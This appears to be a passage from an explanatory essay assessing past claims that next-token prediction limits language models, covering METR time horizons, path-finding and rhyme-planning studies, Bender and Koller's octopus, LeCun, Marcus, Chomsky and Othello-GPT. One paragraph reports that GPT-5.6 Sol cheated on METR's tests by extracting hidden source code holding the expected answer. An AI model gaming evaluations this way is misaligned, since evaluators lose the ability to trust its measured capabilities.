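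The time a task takes a human is also a poor substitute for the number of tokens, and it doesn't track difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is in the flat part, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot.

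The two horizons aren't separate measurements either. METR reads both off a single fitted curve:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls. The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons depends only on $\beta$. METR originally estimated $\beta$ separately for each agent, but Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier METR finding that a single $\beta$ for all agents predicts new results better. With a single $\beta$, every agent has the same ratio, so part of the unusually wide gap between the two horizons for Opus 4.5 may be noise. The gap also puzzled Ord, who had expected a more human-like $k$ for this model, but Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents.

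The uncertainty is greatest at the high levels of reliability that much useful work requires. The kind of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's does. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right.

### The latest horizons

METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, its estimate of roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

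Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these 228 tasks, only five of which are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

In June, METR (2026) had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model it had tested on its standard agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and it trusted none of them. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

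METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program can score them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests. On METR's tasks, he estimates that Mythos Preview reaches 80% success at about four hours. So METR's task lengths can't be applied to ordinary work.

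Models are still less reliable on long tasks than on short ones, as LeCun expected. But GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about four minutes, and models that still write one token at a time have since reached many hours. His formula is consistent with this if $e$ is now much smaller, but it can't be used to predict how small $e$ can become.

### Planning failures in GPT-4

The second argument is about decisions that depend on what comes later. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave several examples in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023), after testing an early version of GPT-4. The model often got short sums wrong when it had to give the result immediately, but did much better when it wrote out the steps. It also had trouble writing a poem whose last line had to repeat the words of the first in reverse order and still be grammatical. To succeed, the model would have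 had to choose a first line that was also grammatical in reverse.

Bubeck and colleagues distinguished tasks a writer can do bit by bit from tasks that need an idea before the writing starts. They suggested that GPT-4 was weak at the second kind because it generates each word from the text so far, with no separate place to draft or revise. This explanation is plausible, but they had no version of GPT-4 trained another way for comparison. A person answering at once, without notes, might fail at some of the same tasks.

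### The path-finding task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a much simpler task to show how training itself could prevent a model from learning to plan. They distinguished this failure from LeCun's argument, which assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well but makes errors while generating text. In their task, the model never learns to predict one crucial token.

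The task uses a "path-star" graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point. The model gets a shuffled list of the links, the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small example with two paths:

- Links: 7→9, 5→4, 1→8, 5→2, 2→7, 4→1
- Start: 5
- Goal: 9
- Answer: 5, 2, 7, 9

A person can solve this by working backwards from the goal, 9. The link to 9 comes from 7, the link to 7 from 2, and the link to 2 from 5. The only decision is the first step, because 5 leads to both 2 and 4.

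In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in view, which researchers call teacher forcing. The steps look like this:

1. Given 5, the model has to predict 2. Nothing next to 5 in the list shows whether 2 or 4 is right, so it has to trace the path back from 9.
2. Given 5 and 2, it has to predict 7. It can simply find the link that starts with 2, and can ignore the goal.
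3. Given 5, 2 and 7, it has to predict 9. Again, it can find the link that starts with 7.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut in the last two steps the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. The shortcut works because the model can infer the rest of the answer from the correct first step.

The shortcut also removes training that would have helped with the first step. If the model couldn't see the earlier tokens, it would have to find 7 by looking up what leads to 9, and could then learn to find 2 by looking one link further back. With the shortcut, its loss on 7 and 9 soon falls close to zero, so these tokens no longer help it learn to trace a path backwards. It has to learn the whole search from the first step alone. More data doesn't remove the shortcut, because it works on every example.

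The models that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained ended up choosing a path at random, so with two paths they were right about half the time. After a wrong first step, a model follows the links correctly to the wrong end. Errors don't accumulate along the way, and the models would be no less accurate on a longer path, so LeCun's formula doesn't describe this failure.

A model that assigns equal probability to two paths has a cross-entropy loss of 0.693 nats on the first step, while one that assigns all the probability to the right path has a loss of zero. Training doesn't produce the second model even though its loss is lower, so the choice of loss isn't a simple explanation for the failure either.

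Two experiments support this account. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had models write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, the task became easy because each step was a simple lookup. They also hid the correct earlier tokens during training, so the model had to work out the whole path from the question. This helped in some cases but not consistently. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) accepts this partial success as further evidence against teacher forcing. But it also shows that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other set-ups, and that part of the difficulty comes from how the task is represented, so the failure doesn't follow from next-token prediction alone.

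### Choosing the rhyme first

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) reports direct evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and looked at its internal state before it began the second line. It was already representing possible last words for that line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end.

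When they then suppressed "rabbit" in that internal state, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", although this didn't rhyme. So the model was using the chosen word to compose the words before it.

This is better evidence of planning than fluent verse, which could come from memorised rhymes. It also shows that next-token training can produce planning, since the model would have learned most of what it knows about verse from that training. This is perhaps because a poet who has "rabbit" in mind chooses the earlier words to suit it. A model that can guess the rhyme early will predict each of those words better, so training reinforces the guess at each of them. In the path-finding task, knowing the destination helps predict only the first step.

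A line of verse is short, though, so the experiment doesn't show how far ahead a model can plan without writing anything down. Reasoning models have less need to plan this way. On the path-finding task, such a model could use its chain of thought to write out the path from the goal and then reverse it, or to follow one path, see that it ends in the wrong place, and try another. Agents also have to organise their work on tasks that take people many hours, but they can keep a plan in their notes and change it when a test fails, so success on these tasks is weak evidence of planning inside the network.

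### The five questions

1. **When did someone first state the claim?** LeCun published his formula in March 2023, before METR's measurements, so his claim that long answers would stay unreliable is an advance prediction. It is a vague one, because he gave no error rate. Bubeck and colleagues explained planning failures that they had already seen. Bachmann and Nagarajan had an argument for why training would fail and built the path-finding task to fit it, but they published the argument and the results together.

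2. **When did someone test it?** LeCun's thread reported no experiment. Ord tested the idea of a constant failure rate two years later, on agents with tools, which can check and repair their work more easily than the formula assumes. The tests of path-finding came with the claim in 2024, and the study of rhyme followed a year later.

3. **Which part of the training did it rest on?** LeCun's argument rests on how a model generates text, not on the loss or the data. Bachmann and Nagarajan's rests on training with correct earlier tokens, and on data in which a single token carries the whole decision. The architecture also matters, because the network has to trace the path back before it writes anything. Neither argument involves the tokenizer.

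4. **What did the first test show?** Ord's first analysis found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data reasonably well, but he changed his mind within a year. The path-finding test showed that ordinary training can leave a model guessing on a task that is trivial for a person. It was a good test of that claim, but didn't show that the same shortcut had caused GPT-4's planning failures.

5. **How does it stand in 2026?** LeCun's argument fails as a proof that long answers must go wrong, because models can recover from errors and their failure rates aren't constant. The weaker claim that longer tasks are less reliable still holds, for people as well as for AI agents. The claim that next-token training teaches no planning is false, at least over a line of verse. The path-finding failure still stands for models trained in the original way, and nobody has established how often ordinary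 text contains decisions that are as hard to learn.

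## Claims that text prediction could never produce certain abilities

LeCun's formula concerned the reliability of long answers. He and other critics have also claimed that no model, whatever its size, could learn certain things from text, and some offered tests that readers could try. Models have since passed several of these tests. Others remain open, and some critics reply that passing such tests proves little.

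### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Two linguists made the best-known argument of this kind. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They call the observable side of language its form, such as marks on a page. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation between forms and something outside language:

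$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of things people intend to communicate, and $M$ is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intent it can convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A language model's training text contains expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn $M$ from that text.

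They illustrate this with a thought experiment:

1. A and B, who both speak English, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph.
2. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A himself. Small talk gives him little trouble, because a reply only has to fit the conversation.
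4. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may accept this, but only because she reads a meaning into it.
5. A bear chases A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has never connected words with things, so he can't help.

The last step of the argument is weak. O couldn't pick out a stick from a row of objects, but A only wants advice in words. To give it, he needs to know how sticks, bears and people relate to one another, and text describes many such relations. Bender and Koller reply that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This assumes that he can only memorise, whereas a general procedure, such as adding numbers column by column, works on endless new cases.

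O also has very little to learn from in the story. A person who had only ever heard two people's small talk might know nothing about bears either, whereas language models have been trained on survival guides. So a chatbot that gives good advice about bears doesn't refute the story itself. But Bender and Koller say the amount of text makes no difference, so their general claim covers these models too.

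### A bear, some sticks and a sum

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and published the first five answers. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, and give the bear all the sticks afterwards. GPT-2 had evidently learned which words go with bears and sticks, but none of its advice was useful. Bender and Koller set no standard for a passing answer, so nobody can say exactly when a model first passed.

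Their other example is a sum, which has one right answer. GPT-2 continued "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They described this sum as "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported a counterexample to that claim in May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented their paper in July. It introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, whose largest version got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no worked examples in the prompt and 100% with some. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict text, so it was a language model in Bender and Koller's sense.

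GPT-3's training text was collected too early to include their paper, but "three plus five equals eight" must appear in many other places, so GPT-3 could have answered that question from memory. The two-digit sums are a better test. OpenAI also searched the training text for the three-digit sums it tested and found fewer than 1% of them. GPT-J, another model trained only on text, also got most additions right, although it did better on common numbers. Both models seem to have learned more than a list of sums, though not a fully general method.

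Bender and Koller's reason for the claim was that arithmetic is a world outside language. That reason would apply just as well to later models, although the word "current" could be read as limiting the claim to the language models of 2019.

### Does a correct answer show understanding?

Bender and Koller's main claim is about meaning, and a model might get a sum right without understanding it. They anticipate this kind of reply when they discuss translation. Some systems had learned to translate between two languages by training on separate text in each, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller suggest that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, which would seem to contradict their conclusion, it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

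This reply is consistent, but anyone who always gives it can no longer use the theory to predict errors, because they would conclude that whatever a model learned to do hadn't required meaning. The original paper, however, predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and that O's language would eventually differ from that of someone who could connect words with the world. These are claims about behaviour, although the paper doesn't specify how sensitive the test must be.

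The claim about meaning is still open. Bender and Koller's talk slides, which Bender used in a 2023 course, repeat it without restriction. Whether it is true depends partly on what counts as meaning, and models answering more questions correctly won't settle that.

### Two tests that nobody has run as written

Bender and Koller proposed two further tests. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. It then has to give a program's output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate collection of photos, with nothing to connect the two. It then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call these tests "ridiculous" because the training data lack the information the model needs, which is the point they want to make.

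Models can now often work out what short programs do, as GPT-4 did in the tests by Wu and colleagues. These results don't meet the conditions of the Java test, because GPT-4 was trained on explanations of code as well as code, and it had been through post-training.

GitHub also contains unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary, because a unit test is text like any other, and a model that can work out the expected result will predict it better. To run the Java test fairly, researchers would have to remove every such example from the training text, and nobody appears to have done this with a large model.

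Chatbots can also answer questions about photos, but developers usually train them on images paired with text, which the photo test doesn't allow. Bender and Koller say such data could teach a model some meaning, so the success of these chatbots is compatible with their argument and doesn't invalidate the photo test as they wrote it.

### LeCun's object on a table

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone can see that the object will move too, but LeCun said, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He added that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it, because the information was not in any text.

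Perhaps hardly anyone had written this down, but a model can learn a fact that no text explains if the fact helps it predict what people do write. Suppose a story says that a woman left her cup on a trolley, pushed the trolley to the window, and later found her cup by the window. A model that has learned that cups move with trolleys might give the final "window" a probability of 80%, for a loss of 0.223 nats. One that hasn't might give it 10%, for a loss of 2.303 nats. Stories, recipes and accident reports contain many such passages, and training on them pushes a model to keep track of where things are.

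There is no agreed date on which a model first passed LeCun's test. People usually credit ChatGPT (November 2022) or GPT-4 (March 2023), based on individual conversations posted online. Most of GPT-4's pretraining text dates from before October 2021, so GPT-4 probably didn't learn the answer from the interview. Later models could have, because transcripts that include the answer are now on the web.

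Harder questions of the same kind are more informative. Bubeck and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs in three rows of three on the book and resting the laptop on top. That is only one question, but the answer required some grasp of weight and balance. In 2020, GPT-3 had scored over 80% on two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI warned that some of those questions might have been in GPT-3's training text.

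Current models also learn from images, but that doesn't defend LeCun's claim about this example, because GPT-3 learned only from text and the version of GPT-4 that Bubeck and colleagues tested had no image input. Post-training is also a weak defence, since people's ratings of chatbot answers contain little information about furniture.

LeCun claimed more broadly that a machine can't become intelligent "purely from text", because text contains so little of what we need to know about the world. He has kept to this view. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a Paris talk in which he said that just scaling up language models would never lead to human-level AI. The Decoder reports that he credits these models with superhuman knowledge in text form but denies that they understand physical reality. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he sees the approach as essentially a dead end and thinks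 better systems will have to process images, video, audio and scientific data instead of relying on huge amounts of text.

LeCun wants a world model that predicts the results of actions so that a machine can plan. A chatbot could answer the question about the table and still be unable to guide a robot around a kitchen. That distinction is fair, but his 2022 example was about whether a model could learn a particular fact.

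The broader claim is hard to test with the leading models of 2026 because they have trained on more than text. If one of them reached human-level intelligence, LeCun could credit the images or the reinforcement learning, and if none did, that wouldn't show that the limits of text were the reason.

His claim is about the data, and he shares the assumption that training a model to predict can teach it about the world. In the 2022 interview he called filling in missing information the best approach anyone had proposed, and he wanted to apply it to video. In an interview that the American Academy of Arts & Sciences published in 2026, he described the hope that a system trained through prediction will learn the underlying structure of its data.

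### Marcus's lists of questions

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong. Scott Alexander reprinted many of them in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gives the total as five.

GPT-3 came out that summer and answered many of the questions correctly in informal tests. In August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new list of GPT-3's failures. In one, someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3's continuation has the person die. Later models got many of these questions right. Alexander describes this as a cycle in which critics keep finding slightly harder tasks and treating those as the mark of true intelligence.

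Marcus drew a broader conclusion from these lists of particular models' mistakes. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he recalls that LeCun dismissed his early examples as failures at maths by machines that nobody had trained to do maths. Marcus answered that the real problem was the lack of "robust world models" of how events unfold, and he says he still stands by this completely.

On this view, later successes on the same questions don't refute him, because he offered the failures only as symptoms. But they weaken his evidence. If GPT-2's mistake about trophies showed that it had no world model, we need to explain why larger models stopped making that mistake when nobody had deliberately given them a world model.

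In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander suggests Marcus might respond that even a model that answered every question correctly could be using something like a giant lookup table instead of a world model. Alexander doubts that people have neat world models either. Marcus agrees that each generation of GPT solves more problems than the last, so they disagree mainly about what later models would still lack.

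Marcus's questions were public, and developers may have trained later models on them or on similar ones. New variations are therefore a better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 still failed most riddles that lacked the usual trick, which fits Marcus's claim that models' knowledge is not robust. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got most of them right, so the failure is not inevitable for language models.

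In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus calls himself modestly optimistic about machines reaching human-level intelligence, but he doesn't expect it to come from large language models. As with LeCun, nobody can yet say whether he is right about that.

### Chomsky on possible and impossible languages

In March 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in a *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain, and can't distinguish the possible from the impossible. They gave the example "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't reason with John. They thought such programs "may well" interpret it to mean that John won't talk to other people.

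Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT within days and reported correct explanations. This is weak evidence, because linguists had discussed the sentence in print for decades and the model may have been trained on those discussions. A better test would use many new sentences with the same structure. The forecast is also cautious ("may well"), so a correct answer does little to undermine the essay as a whole.

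The essay also claimed, more firmly, that these programs learn human languages no more easily than languages that are impossible for humans. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text in ways that made it unlike any human language, for example by shuffling the words or placing a marker a fixed number of words after the verb. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, although some of the differences were small.

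This is much better evidence than a conversation with a chatbot, because each model saw only one version of the language and the researchers controlled all of its training data. It counts against the claim that language models learn both kinds equally well. It doesn't show that they learn the way children do, or that they can explain the rules they follow.

### Learning a board from a list of moves

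The failed predictions share an error. The cross-entropy loss doesn't require a model to represent numbers, tables or anything else in the world, but training may still produce such representations if they are an efficient way to predict the text. Critics assumed that training wouldn't produce what the loss didn't require. Alexander's withdrawn claim about rhyme relied on a similar assumption.

Kenneth Li and colleagues showed how this can happen in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The training data gave each game only as a list of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", and included neither the board nor the rules.

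A move is legal in Othello only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, so which moves are legal depends on the whole position. Suppose that 50 squares are empty, ten moves are legal, and the player picks one of these ten at random. A model that knows only which squares are empty does best by treating all 50 alike. A model that knows the position can treat just the ten legal moves alike. Their average losses are

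$$\ln 50 = 3.912 \text{ nats} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 10 = 2.303 \text{ nats.}$$

So a model can lower its loss on that move by 1.609 nats by working out the board position, even though the loss function has no term for the board.

After training on millions of randomly generated games, the model ranked an illegal move first only about 0.01% of the time. It still almost always ranked a legal move first in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of the training data, so it wasn't just repeating memorised games.

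Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. Simple linear probes did badly, but slightly more complex ones were wrong on only about 2% of squares. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also work well if they classify discs as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white.

To check whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers to represent a different position. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position, even when no real game could have reached that position. This is strong evidence that the model used an internal board to choose its moves.

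Bender and Koller could reply that a board position is only a hidden structure in the moves. They accept that a model might learn grammatical structure from form alone, but don't count that as meaning. However, their definition of meaning covers communication about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems, and an Othello board seems to be one. The experiment shows that a model can learn the state of a small world from text that only reports what happens in it. It doesn't show that the model understood what a player intended, and random games have no players with intentions.

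Othello is an unusually favourable case because it has a few simple rules and a model can work out the exact position from the moves alone. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always gave legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' answers, it contained many streets that don't exist. The models also did much worse when they had to take detours. This supports Marcus's point that a model can predict well without a robust world model.

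But training does not always produce an ability that would lower the loss. On the path-finding task, for example, ordinary training left the models guessing. To predict what a model will learn, we need to know which solutions would lower the loss, which of those the network can represent, and how easily training can find them.

### The five questions

1. **When did someone first state the claim?** Bender and Koller published theirs in 2020, after a debate on Twitter that *To Dissect an Octopus* traces back to 2018. They had already seen GPT-2 fail at the sum, but the claim about "any pure LM" was a prediction about models they hadn't tested. LeCun's claim from January 2022 was also an advance prediction, and a very clear one. Marcus collected failures he had already observed and predicted that the underlying weakness would remain. Chomsky and colleagues published their claims in March 2023,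 over three months after the release of ChatGPT.

2. **When did someone test it?** OpenAI's results on arithmetic came out in May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented their paper. Users tried LeCun's example and Chomsky's sentence informally, and the controlled test of impossible languages followed in 2024. Nobody seems to have run the Java or photo test under the conditions that Bender and Koller set.

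3. **Which part of the training did it rest on?** Bender and Koller's argument rests on the data, which contain form without anything outside language. LeCun's also rests on the data, because he thinks text contains too little about the physical world. Marcus blames the whole approach for not building world models. Chomsky and colleagues blame a way of learning that, in their view, places no limits on what it can learn. None of these arguments depends on the tokenizer.

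4. **What did the first test show?** GPT-3's results refuted the claim about arithmetic, on thousands of sums. The evidence on LeCun's table and Chomsky's sentence is much thinner, since it comes mostly from single conversations. Othello-GPT did not test any of these claims directly, but it showed that a model can learn about a world that its training text never describes.

5. **How does it stand in 2026?** The specific predictions about arithmetic and the object on the table have failed. The claim that language models learn impossible languages just as easily has some good evidence against it, from small models. The photo test still stands, and the claim about meaning is no closer to being settled. Whether text alone could lead to human-level intelligence is also unknown, and may stay unknown because developers no longer train their leading models on text alone.
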